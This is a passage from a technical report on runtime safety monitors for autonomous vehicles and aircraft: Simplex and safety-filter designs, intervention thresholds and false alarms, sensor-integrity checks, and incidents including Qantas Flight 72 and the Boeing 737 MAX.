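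The program first produced a rough answer, then kept halving its time step and repeating the calculation until it reached its time limit of 25 milliseconds. On the real car's small computer, it took about 10 milliseconds on average. It exceeded the limit in at most 0.03% of checks, or roughly once every three minutes.

The monitor had a mixed effect on collisions in simulations, which consisted of five one-minute runs in each setting. A controller that followed the centre line of the track crashed in every run in several settings without the monitor, but never crashed with it. A neural network steering from camera images did less well. At 1.5 m/s, with obstacles and two opponents, it crashed in all five runs without the monitor and in four with it.

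In one case, a controller that steered towards the widest gap had no collisions at 0.5 m/s with two opponents without the monitor, but crashed in every run with it. One possible reason is that the backup controller, which drove at no more than 0.3 m/s, left a slow car in the way of opponents driving at 0.5 m/s.

This design also lacks two parts of the induction proof. The program simulated the primary function's command but not the backup, so a successful check showed that the command would cause no collision within a second, but not that the backup would still work afterwards. The design had no terminal safe set, and nobody had verified the backup controller. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that their car could therefore enter an inevitable collision state. In later runs they eliminated every collision by predicting much further ahead, but the slow controller then drove far more of the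 time.

They also measured the effect of uncertainty in the car's model, using more than 6,000 one-minute runs. They let the model's parameters vary by a growing percentage and recorded the total area of the predicted boxes and the share of time the neural network kept control.

| Uncertainty in the model | Area, exact position known | Network in control | Area, position estimated from sensors | Network in control |
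|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 | 80% | 10.2 | 77% |
| 20% | 14.6 | 63% | 23.5 | 58% |
| 30% | 24.1 | 45% | 34.4 | 42% |
| 45% | 47.7 | 38% | 2,443 | 2% |

With moderate uncertainty, the network still drove most of the time. When the largest modelling error was combined with a position estimated from sensors, the boxes became so large that the network almost never drove. Better models and position estimates therefore improve performance as well as safety, because the monitor can let the network drive more often without weakening its guarantee.

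### Black-Box Simplex

The induction proof requires a safe backup path in every cycle, but it doesn't matter how the path was found. Engineers using the original Simplex architecture had to prove in advance that the backup controller was safe, which is difficult for vehicles with complicated dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that proof with a check of each individual plan. A cycle has four steps:

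1. The primary function proposes a command.
2. An unverified backup controller extends it into a whole sequence of commands that should end safely.
3. A trusted decision module simulates the sequence. If the sequence would keep the vehicle safe permanently, the module stores it in place of the previous one.
4. The module carries out the next command from whichever sequence it has stored.

If the backup controller produces a dangerous plan or no plan, or if the check takes too long, the vehicle continues along the stored sequence. The paper proves, by the same induction as before, that the vehicle remains safe whatever the two controllers produce, if it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. The module also depends on an accurate model of the vehicle, or on reachable sets that cover the model's errors.

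A module that rejected every new sequence would satisfy this theorem but would be useless, so a second theorem gives conditions under which the primary function always keeps control. The primary function's commands must always leave an escape, the backup controller must always find one, and the decision module must always recognise it. If the backup controller fails to find an available escape, control is taken from the primary function more often than necessary, but the vehicle remains safe.

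In one experiment, 12 simulated robots had to cross a circle of radius 10 units while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The researchers made the controllers unreliable by cutting their calculations short. The decision module rejected ten proposed sequences. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller proposed paths that crossed, but the robots stayed safe by following the stored sequence.

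The terminal condition in this experiment has a flaw. It required that the straight lines along which any two robots were heading at the end of a sequence did not cross. Two robots approaching each other on parallel tracks 0.5 units apart would satisfy this condition and then pass well inside the 1.7 limit. Such an encounter is unlikely because the backup controller steered the robots outwards from the centre, but the proof relies on the condition to rule it out.

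The second experiment used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle from evenly spaced points around it. The terminal condition required the aircraft to be nearly level and the distance between every pair to increase for several seconds. This is sounder than the first experiment's condition, because two aircraft that are moving apart will keep moving apart if they then fly straight at constant speed. The backup controller consisted of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have mostly analysed ACAS Xu with two aircraft, so larger groups were a severe test.

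| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex (limit 1,500 ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone let aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, the distance that defines a near mid-air collision. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them on long detours, whereas Black-Box Simplex allowed nearly direct routes. The 15 aircraft circled the centre as if on a roundabout, though nobody had programmed them to do so.

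These results come from simulations in which the decision module used the same model as the simulated aircraft, so its predictions were right. Two of the 15 aircraft cleared the 1,500-foot limit by only half a foot, so almost any gust would have taken them inside it, though not inside the 500-foot limit. Computing time is another obstacle. Mehmood and colleagues could simulate one aircraft 55 times faster than real time on a laptop. The system chose new commands every two seconds, which gave the laptop time to simulate about seven seconds of flight for all 15 aircraft, but each aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle. A real system would need much faster code or many processors working in parallel.

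Reachable sets took less time to compute for the seven simpler robots than for the F-16 because the robots' motion, unlike the F-16's, follows linear equations. Computing sets that covered sensor errors or disturbances took about two milliseconds or less for all seven robots.

### Searching for a better escape

A fixed backup manoeuvre may fail where another would have worked, so a predictive safety filter searches for an escape in every cycle. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the filter as looking for a sequence of commands that satisfies the constraints, ends in the terminal safe set, and begins with a command as close as possible to the primary function's command. If the primary function's command leaves an escape, the filter passes it unchanged. The terminal set can be small and simple because planning ahead enlarges the region that the filter can certify.

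The search is harder than simulating one fixed manoeuvre. For linear dynamics with constraints made of flat surfaces, it is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. For nonlinear dynamics it is nonconvex, so the software may fail to find an escape even when one exists. Storing a plan, as Black-Box Simplex does, is a natural remedy because the vehicle can follow the last good plan whenever the search fails.

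Constructing a valid terminal safe set is also difficult. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* identifies doing so during operation as the main challenge for robots in unfamiliar surroundings, because the set depends on obstacles the robot has only just detected. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) proves recursive feasibility for learned dynamics models by the usual induction, but it must also assume a limit on how uncertain the network's prediction is when the plan reaches the terminal set.

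Checks based on a backup can also be needlessly cautious. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared methods in a simulated corridor, where a robot limited to 1.5 m/s had to reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at 3 m/s. The backup was to retreat into a pocket in the side wall. Model predictive shielding, which tests one more step of the primary function followed by the backup, left the primary function in control 55% of the time, but it kept sending the robot back to the pocket and the robot never reached the goal. A filter based on control barrier functions, which limit how fast the margin may shrink, left the primary function in control only 29% of the time, and the robot also failed to reach the goal.

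A method called gatekeeper searched for the latest time, up to ten seconds ahead, at which control could switch from the primary function to the backup. It left the primary function in control 87.5% of the time, and the robot reached the goal. The search took about 11 milliseconds, or 1.3 milliseconds when the computer tested the candidate switching times in parallel. In a simulation of overtaking on a motorway, gatekeeper never intervened, while shielding took control about a third of the time to make an unnecessary lane change. Each result is an average of only five trials.

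Gatekeeper's extra freedom depends on predicting what the primary function will do over several seconds. It can accept a state from which an immediate retreat would fail, if the simulation shows that a retreat will become possible later. In the meantime, the vehicle is safe only if the primary function does what the simulation predicted. Kim and colleagues could reasonably assume this because they used simple controllers with known rules. Nobody can simulate a human pilot this way, and a large learned controller may react to camera images that the simulation cannot reproduce. For either, testing a single step is more cautious but relies only on the command the monitor has already received.

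## Deciding when and how the monitor intervenes

Once a monitor can compute the safety margin, its designers must decide how small the margin may become before the monitor acts. They must also decide whether the monitor then replaces the primary function's command or only adjusts it.

### Switches and safety filters

A switch can output only the primary function's command or the backup's, whereas a safety filter can output any command the actuators can carry out. In each cycle, the filter searches for the command that is closest to the requested one while keeping the safety margin from shrinking too fast.

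The limit on how fast the margin may shrink comes from Nagumo's theorem. Let h(x) be the safety margin in state x, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and let ḣ be its rate of change. Under mild conditions, the vehicle cannot leave the set if ḣ ≥ 0 whenever h = 0. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a filter can't use this rule directly, because the rule has no effect until the vehicle is exactly on the boundary. Engineers therefore use a condition that applies throughout the safe set:

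ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here u is the command, and α is a function that is zero at zero and increases with h. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. If every safe state has an available command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh. With γ at 1 per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by at most 20 metres a second, and a margin of 2 metres by at most 2 metres a second.

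The filter then solves a small optimisation problem, in which u_des is the command that the primary function requested:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

For the car heading for a wall, the margin is h = d − v²/(2b). Let u be the acceleration, negative for braking. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, so ḣ = −v − vu/b. The condition becomes

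u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

With b at 6 m/s², γ at 1 per second and the car at 20 m/s, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to the wall | Margin | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 66.7 m | 14 m/s², more than the car can produce |
| 63.3 m | 30 m | 3 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

If the driver asks for 3 m/s², the filter starts to reduce the acceleration about 63 metres from the wall, then brakes harder as the margin shrinks. A switch would allow the full 3 m/s² until 33 metres and then apply full braking, a change of 9 m/s² in one cycle. The filter is gentler because it acts earlier, but a larger γ delays it. At 5 per second, the car can accelerate until it is 37.3 metres from the wall. Both designs also need the allowances for delay and sensor error described in the previous section.

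The condition can always be met here, because full braking keeps the margin constant. If h were simply the distance to the wall, its rate of change would be −v whatever the command, so the filter could not enforce the condition.

### Choosing between them

A switch is easier to certify than a filter because engineers can verify the backup manoeuvre in advance, and the remaining trusted code only has to run a check and choose one of two commands. A filter may output a command that nobody has tested, and the program that computes it becomes part of the trusted code. Hobbs and colleagues describe the switching design as a near-term route to certification.

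The optimisation can also take an unpredictable amount of time. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) timed several filters. The slowest run took about 14 times as long as the median run for one type of filter, and about 9,000 times as long for another type in its worst configuration. A monitor with a fixed cycle must allow for these slow runs.

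Sometimes the filter finds no permitted command. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) compared a barrier filter with a Simplex switch as protection for a learning controller. The filter reduced safety violations but performed worse than the switch. Its optimisation was sensitive to the choice of parameters and frequently had no solution near the safety boundary, where the filter is most needed. A valid control barrier function guarantees that a solution exists, so this one probably assumed more control authority than the actuators had. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases, so engineers who use a filter may still have to verify a backup.

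The filter's advantage is its smoother response. An abrupt switch can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment on board and make passengers uncomfortable. These effects matter much more for a system that corrects a car's steering several times an hour than for one that acts once in a pilot's career.

In a motorway simulation by Kim and colleagues, a barrier filter left the primary function's command unchanged 60.8% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a switch that looked one step ahead. These percentages are somewhat unfair to the filter, because a slight correction counts the same as a complete takeover. The filter also took 27.9 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.6 for the switch, in a 50-millisecond cycle.

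How a designer tunes the filter also affects the result. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) simulated a small racing car and measured its progress by the number of gates it passed. They varied the decay rate, which corresponds to γ, and in one case added a small buffer to the margin.

| Decay rate | Buffer | Runs without a collision | Gates passed |
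|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100% | 120.8 |
| 2 | none | 98% | 125.5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 100% | 124.9 |

The buffer seems the better choice, since it eliminated the collisions and reduced the gate count by 0.6, whereas the lower decay rate reduced it by 4.7. But each setting was tested in only 100 runs, and a filter with a true collision rate of 2% would still have a 13% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision. The experiment therefore can't establish that the buffer made the car safer.

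### Chatter and the return of control

A switch that has engaged the backup needs a rule for returning control. Without a good rule, control may pass rapidly back and forth, which engineers call chatter.

Suppose the driver in the wall example keeps pressing the accelerator, and the brakes deliver 7 m/s² instead of the 6 that the monitor assumes. At 20 m/s, each tenth-of-a-second cycle of braking adds about 0.33 metres to the margin. After about nine cycles, the margin is large enough for the check to succeed, and the driver regains control. One cycle of acceleration uses up the three metres gained, and the brakes come on again. The car lurches from hard braking to acceleration and back about once a second.

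A common remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold for taking control and a higher one for returning it. If the monitor takes control when the margin reaches zero but returns it only at four metres, the car brakes continuously for 1.7 seconds and slows to 8 m/s before the driver regains control. The designer should create the gap by raising the threshold for returning control, because lowering the threshold for taking it would use up distance that the car needs for braking.

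Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor unlatched if it returns control as soon as the violation condition clears. A latched monitor keeps the backup engaged until a separate release condition is met. For example, the backup may have to run for a fixed time or reach a particular state, or a person may have to inspect the system and reset it. Auto GCAS stays latched only until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground. The racing cars tested by Musau and colleagues used a similar rule, returning control after 30 successful checks in a row.

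Latching prevents chatter but makes a false alarm more serious. If an unlatched monitor misreads one sensor sample, the car brakes for a tenth of a second, whereas a monitor that latches until the car has stopped would leave it stationary in traffic after the same error.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. Besides hysteresis, they suggest blending, which means moving the output gradually from one controller's command to the other's. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes blending as hard to verify because the handover is continuous. A mixture of two safe commands may also be unsafe. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged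 command steers into the tree.

Sources disagree on whether filters eliminate chatter. Hobbs and colleagues write that smooth filtering does, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* lists chatter among the weaknesses of barrier filters. Hobbs and colleagues' claim concerns an ideal filter whose output varies smoothly. Real filters work in discrete steps with noisy measurements, so designers should test for chatter in either design.

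### Who can overrule the monitor

The requirements for Auto GCAS let the pilot interrupt a recovery, start one manually or turn the system off. The pilot can also select smaller safety buffers for low flying, which give less protection. The system must notify the pilot when a recovery begins and ends, and record data about each recovery. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system.

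An unconscious pilot can't use an override, so having one doesn't weaken that pilot's protection, but a disoriented pilot could use it to cancel a needed recovery. The designers accepted that risk, in keeping with their decision to rank doing no harm above preventing collisions.

Only a person or an independent, trusted component should be able to disable the monitor. If the primary function is software, it should not have that authority, because a fault that makes it dangerous could also make it disable the monitor. The response to a failure inside the monitor also depends on who is in control. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, which leaves a trained pilot flying the aircraft. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its designers may prefer to stop the car while its remaining equipment still works.

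### The threshold as a trade between two errors

A monitor that acts late may miss a hazard, while one that acts early causes nuisance activations, where there was no hazard or the operator would have dealt with it in time. Moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other.

Suppose the measured margin has a normally distributed error, and the monitor acts when the measurement falls below a buffer. For a single check, the table gives the chance that the monitor fails to act when the true margin is zero, and the chance that it acts unnecessarily when the true margin is four metres.

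| Buffer | Standard deviation of the error | Fails to act at 0 m | Acts at 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 m | 1 m | 0.13% | 16% |
| 2 m | 0.5 m | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Raising the buffer from two metres to three makes the monitor much less likely to miss a necessary intervention but causes seven times as many unnecessary ones. Halving the measurement error reduces both kinds of mistake. A designer who can't find an acceptable threshold therefore needs better sensors or a better model of the vehicle.

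The acceptable balance between missed hazards and needless interventions depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with the doors of a lift. A lift must almost never fail to detect a person in the doorway, but it can reopen its doors needlessly many times a day without much harm. A fighter aircraft that pulls up for no reason interrupts its mission and may endanger the aircraft beside it. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, so too many nuisance activations can also lead to missed hazards. The designers counted a recovery as a nuisance if it began 1.5 seconds or more before the last possible moment.

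### Why most activations may be false

Even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false activations if real hazards are rare. Suppose a monitor makes ten checks a second, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false activation. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it produces a false activation about once every 28 hours. Someone who drives for an hour a day would experience one about every four weeks.

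If a real hazard occurs once in 100,000 hours, there are about 3,600 false activations for each real one. With no other evidence, the chance that an activation reflects a real hazard is therefore about 0.03%. Reducing the ratio to one false activation for each real one would require a false-alarm probability of about 3 in 10 billion per check.

This calculation treats each false alarm as a separate activation, which is reasonable if errors in successive checks are independent. If they are, the chance of two consecutive false alarms is one in a trillion, so a monitor that requires two alarms in a row would activate falsely about once in 28 million hours.

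Real errors often last longer than one check. A shadow on the road, for instance, looks much the same a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the errors come in runs of ten on average, and a monitor that acts on the first alarm has a false activation every 278 hours. Requiring two alarms in a row extends this only to 309 hours, and requiring ten in a row only to about 720. If a radar has the wrong setting, every check may be wrong in the same way, and requiring more alarms in a row will not help.

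Waiting for confirmation also takes time. In the wall example, one extra check adds 0.1 seconds of delay, so the monitor must start braking about three metres further from the wall. Nine extra checks would require about 30 metres more. The monitor would then react to fewer sensor errors but would more often brake before a competent driver would.

### Testing a threshold

Missed hazards are too rare to study in ordinary driving or flying, so engineers create them in simulation. They generate many encounters, vary the speeds, positions and sensor errors, and run each encounter with and without the monitor. The monitor succeeds if it prevents a collision that happens in the run without it. An activation is a nuisance if the encounter would have ended safely without it.

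The simulation should include the whole system, because an accurate safe set doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle. Wang and colleagues tested seven ways of computing a safe set for a simpler simulated car and compared the results with a precise numerical solution. They recorded how often each method wrongly classified a state as safe or as unsafe, then used its safe set in a filter for 100 runs. These are three of the seven:

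| Method | Wrongly safe | Wrongly unsafe | Runs without a collision | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backstepping (derived by hand) | 8.5% | 14.1% | 86% | 61.5 |
| Based on a backup manoeuvre | 2.4% | 7.2% | 73% | 86.9 |
| Neural network | 0% | 36.8% | 100% | 90.5 |

The backup-based method made fewer classification errors than backstepping but led to more collisions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the extra collisions came from the smoothed approximation they used to fit the method into the filter. The neural network wrongly rejected many safe states, yet its car passed the most gates, perhaps because the car rarely needed those states to complete the course.

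Fault injection tests what happens when the monitor's own equipment fails. Engineers freeze a sensor reading, delay a message, shift a radar's alignment or erase a stored setting, then check whether the monitor detects the problem, acts wrongly or fails to act. They should also inject faults during a backup manoeuvre, when the vehicle has the least margin left.

In replay, engineers run the monitor with a proposed threshold on recordings of past operation. They can compare many thresholds on the same data with little effort. But a recording can't show what would have happened after an intervention, because the recorded vehicle continued on its original path.

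In silent or "shadow" running, the monitor operates on a real vehicle but is not connected to the actuators. Engineers log each time it would have acted and check whether it would have been right. This is a good way to measure nuisance activations. At one nuisance activation every 28 hours, 280 hours of driving would yield about ten. If real hazards occur once in 100,000 hours, the same 280 hours would probably contain none, so silent running provides very little evidence about misses. Statistical evidence strong enough for certification requires far more data.

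Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the monitor is in control, how much it changes the command, how close to the boundary it acts, and how large its safe set is. A single measure can mislead. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) reports tests of a safety filter in simulated spacecraft docking. An agent trained with a penalty for violations docked in 80% of attempts without the filter, with about one violation per attempt on average. With the filter on, it docked in only 3%, and the filter intervened at every step. When an agent was trained with the filter running, the average correction was less than half as large, but the intervention and docking rates were the same. Counting only safety violations would have missed that the filter was preventing the spacecraft from docking.

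### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is the most widespread monitor of this kind. The driver acts as the primary function, and the monitor brakes as the backup manoeuvre when sensors indicate an imminent collision.

Its benefits are harder to observe than its mistakes. False braking produces complaints, and most of the official record concerns it, but a prevented crash leaves no report. Measuring the benefit therefore requires comparing crash rates between similar vehicles with and without the system. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the US road safety regulator NHTSA, said that the technology is standard on almost all new light vehicles and "prevents countless crashes", according to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking publication Land Line. His statement included no rate to compare with that of false braking.

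NHTSA opened an investigation of Freightliner trucks in 2023. Land Line cites 18 complaints that trucks braked with no obstacle on the road, sometimes to a stop in their lane. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* adds that the agency reviewed hundreds of reports related to false activations, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The investigation was still open in November 2026. We can't calculate a rate from these reports without knowing how far the trucks had driven, but they show that a false activation can cause the harm the monitor is meant to prevent.

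Repeated checks can't remove an error like the one that led to Paccar's recall in late 2026. Radar software in more than 6,000 Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks could fail to save its settings and revert to a default that placed the radar too far to the left. The truck could then mistake a slow or stationary object in the left lane for one in its path. By 4 November, Paccar had received eight reports of the problem and no reports of injuries. It estimated that 0.1% of the trucks, or about six, had the defect, so either some trucks were reported more than once or the estimate was too low.

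The best-known case of "phantom braking" involved driver-assistance features such as Autopilot rather than emergency braking, so the fault lay in the primary function, not the monitor. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that the cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph at motorway speeds while these features were controlling them. NHTSA closed its four-year investigation of 695,000 Tesla cars in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

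NHTSA had about 300 complaints of phantom braking in Teslas when it opened its investigation, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). Tesla updated the software in 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the investigation closed. Such counts depend partly on publicity. Complaints rose after Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, but also after it announced a phantom-braking recall that year.

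In November 2026, NHTSA postponed the stricter emergency braking requirements that its 2024 rule had set for new light vehicles. It moved the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for major manufacturers and September 2032 for small ones. The agency said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected" and doubted that manufacturers could comply in time. Morrison said the extra time would help make the systems reliable and trusted by drivers. Choosing when to brake is even harder for trucks, because their stopping distance varies with the load. If engineers set the threshold for a full truck, an empty one brakes too early, but if they set it for an empty truck, a full one may not stop in time.

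## Making sure the monitor's inputs can be trusted

A monitor can apply a correct rule and still reach the wrong answer if its inputs are false. In the wall example, a car at 20 m/s needs 42.5 metres to stop. If its sensor reports 60 metres when the true distance is 40, the monitor calculates a margin of 17.5 metres and lets the driver accelerate. The induction proof doesn't rule out this error, because it assumes the measured state is correct.

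Engineers have six main defences, which they usually combine.

| Defence | What it protects against | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | A fault in one device | A cause that affects them all, such as ice or a shared power supply |
| Range and consistency checks | Values that are impossible or contradict other data | A wrong value that is plausible |
| Voting | One wrong value among three or more | Several sensors wrong in the same way |
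| Heartbeat signals | A sensor or data link that has stopped | A working link that carries wrong values |
| Error bounds added to the margin | Ordinary inaccuracy | An error larger than the bound |
| A defined response to lost inputs | Continued operation on missing or rejected data | A situation in which the response is itself unsafe |

The comparisons work only if the sensors are independent, since two copies of one signal always agree. Comparing two independent sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor has it. With three, the software can identify a faulty sensor by its disagreement with the other two. One bad sensor can still corrupt the result if the software averages the readings. If three sensors read 40, 41 and 100 metres, the average is about 60, while the median is 41.

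A heartbeat is a regular signal that shows a component is still working. A counter or time stamp in each message serves as a heartbeat and also reveals old data. At 20 m/s, a distance reading that is half a second old is wrong by ten metres. The sensor should attach the time stamp when it takes the measurement. Otherwise, a working communications chip could keep sending the same old value with a new time.

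The right response to lost inputs depends, as it does when the monitor itself fails, on whether a person can take control.

### How satellite receivers check themselves

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) is a consistency check that aircraft satellite-navigation receivers run on their own measurements. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by timing a signal. An error in the receiver's clock affects all the distances equally, so the receiver needs four satellites to solve for four unknowns, three for position and one for the clock. A fifth satellite lets the receiver detect a fault, and a sixth lets it identify and exclude the faulty satellite.

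A receiver on a straight road with radio beacons is a simple example because it has only two unknowns, its position and its clock error. Suppose the receiver is at 400 metres and its clock error adds 50 metres to every measured distance. Beacons at 0, 1,000 and 2,000 metres should then give readings of 450, 650 and 1,650 metres. If the middle beacon wrongly gives 690, the receiver calculates from the first two readings that it is at 380 metres with a clock error of 70. The last reading should then be 1,690, but it is 1,650, so the receiver detects a fault.

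Suppose the beacon at 0 is faulty and gives 490 instead of 450. The receiver calculates a position of 420 metres and a clock error of 70, which fit the other two readings exactly. The position is wrong by 20 metres, but the check passes because there is no other beacon on that side to compare with the faulty one.

Satellite geometry has the same effect. A RAIM receiver therefore calculates a protection level for the current satellites. A position error larger than this level has only a small specified probability of going undetected. The receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit for the phase of flight, such as 0.3 nautical miles on a non-precision approach. If the protection level exceeds the limit, the crew must not rely on the receiver for that approach, even though its position may be correct.

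Basic RAIM assumes that at most one satellite is faulty. A transmitter that imitates a whole set of satellites can produce false signals that agree with one another, so a consistency check alone would not detect them.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. The incident injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011).

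The aircraft had three units that supplied its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. One began to send brief false values, or spikes, of about 50 degrees when the true angle was about 2 degrees. Investigators concluded that the unit had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another.

The flight-control computers compared all three values but normally used the average of the first two. If either of these differed too much from the median, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then resumed using the current values, so a second spike at that moment could enter the average. The average of 50 and 2 degrees is 26 degrees, high enough to trigger the stall protections, which pushed the nose down.

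The aircraft therefore had independent sensors, a consistency check and a defined response to bad data, but it did not check the value it used when normal operation resumed. Using the median of all three units throughout would also have kept out spikes from a single unit. The investigators knew of no other pitch-down caused by this flaw in over 28 million A330 and A340 flight hours, so even a very large test programme would probably have missed it.

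### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. Boeing added it to improve the aircraft's handling, not as a safety monitor, but like a monitor, it could act against the pilot based on sensor data. It contributed to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

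The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees higher than the right. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and it could activate again five seconds after the pilots trimmed the aircraft back. In the Ethiopian crash, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right never exceeded 15.3, according to the investigators' preliminary report.

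Comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors would have revealed the fault on both flights. The comparison could not have shown which sensor was right, but MCAS could have switched itself off, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Boeing's redesigned MCAS switches off when the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also activates only once for each high angle-of-attack event, which limits the harm if it acts on a false reading.

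### When software must interpret the sensors

An angle-of-attack sensor gives a single number, which is easy to compare with a second sensor's reading. Cameras and lidars produce images or point clouds, and software must work out which parts are obstacles. In most automated cars, a neural network does this. Extra sensors don't help if the network misinterprets all of their data in the same way.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal collisions with published investigation reports. In three, the car did not detect a truck or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored her as a result. A monitor that receives its list of obstacles from the same perception network would miss them too.

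Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that a monitor with its own perception can't be simple enough to verify while also avoiding unnecessary interventions and preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions. For example, snowflakes reflect a lidar's laser beams, so a monitor that reacts to every nearby reflection brakes for snow. If it ignores scattered reflections instead, it may also ignore a thin branch. Software that can distinguish snow from a branch is harder to verify.

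### Making the primary function supply the evidence

In Certified Control, the primary function does the difficult work of interpreting the sensor data, and the monitor checks the result. The primary function submits a certificate containing its proposed command and selected lidar points as evidence that the road is clear. The sensor signs its data cryptographically, so the primary function can choose which points to submit but cannot alter them.

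The monitor checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points span the whole cross-section of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. A laser beam can only reach a distant point through clear air. If no gap is larger than 20 centimetres, for example, nothing wider and taller than that can be standing within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked at least one beam.

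The primary function may leave out reflections from snow as long as enough distant points remain. If it mistakes a branch for snow and removes the branch's reflections too, the gap between the remaining points becomes too large and the monitor rejects the certificate.

Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car with a real lidar. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted certificates when the road behind the confetti was clear. They then used plastic cables to imitate fallen branches and altered the primary function so that it wrongly removed the cables from the lidar data. The monitor rejected the certificate and prevented the unsafe action. These were demonstrations, so they don't establish a failure rate.

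The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the primary function's snow filtering and certificate generation. Two general-purpose libraries accounted for all but 98 of the 2,162, but a monitor that filtered the snow itself would also have depended on such libraries being correct. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand. They also used an automated solver to check, for up to 100 lidar points, that an accepted certificate rules out an obstacle of the specified size.

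The proof has practical limits:

- A tall, very thin object can fit between the points.
- The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.
- The certificate shows that a particular rectangle of road is clear, but establishing that this is the car's lane is a separate problem. The researchers designed certificates for lane detection but had not yet verified the code that checks them.
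- The sensor remains part of the trusted equipment. A signature shows where data came from, not that the measurement was right, and the signed data would need a time stamp to stop the primary function from submitting an old scan.

A fault in the primary function can also cause a false alarm, because the car must intervene even on a clear road if it receives no valid certificate. Jackson and colleagues accept these false alarms but acknowledge that they are a problem when the intervention is risky. The design requires a primary function that can supply evidence for its commands, which is difficult for a single network that turns images directly into steering.

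### A simple detector with known limits

Perception Simplex instead gives the monitor its own simple obstacle detector. To avoid a collision, the monitor needs an obstacle's distance and the part of the road it blocks, but not its type. The detector may underestimate the distance, which only makes the car more cautious, but any overestimate must stay within a known bound.

The detector examines each vertical column of lidar points from the ground upwards. It marks the start of an obstacle where the slope between successive points changes by more than a set angle (10 degrees in the tests). *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) shows that this method is certain to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and its settings. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts these limits to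 an air taxi.

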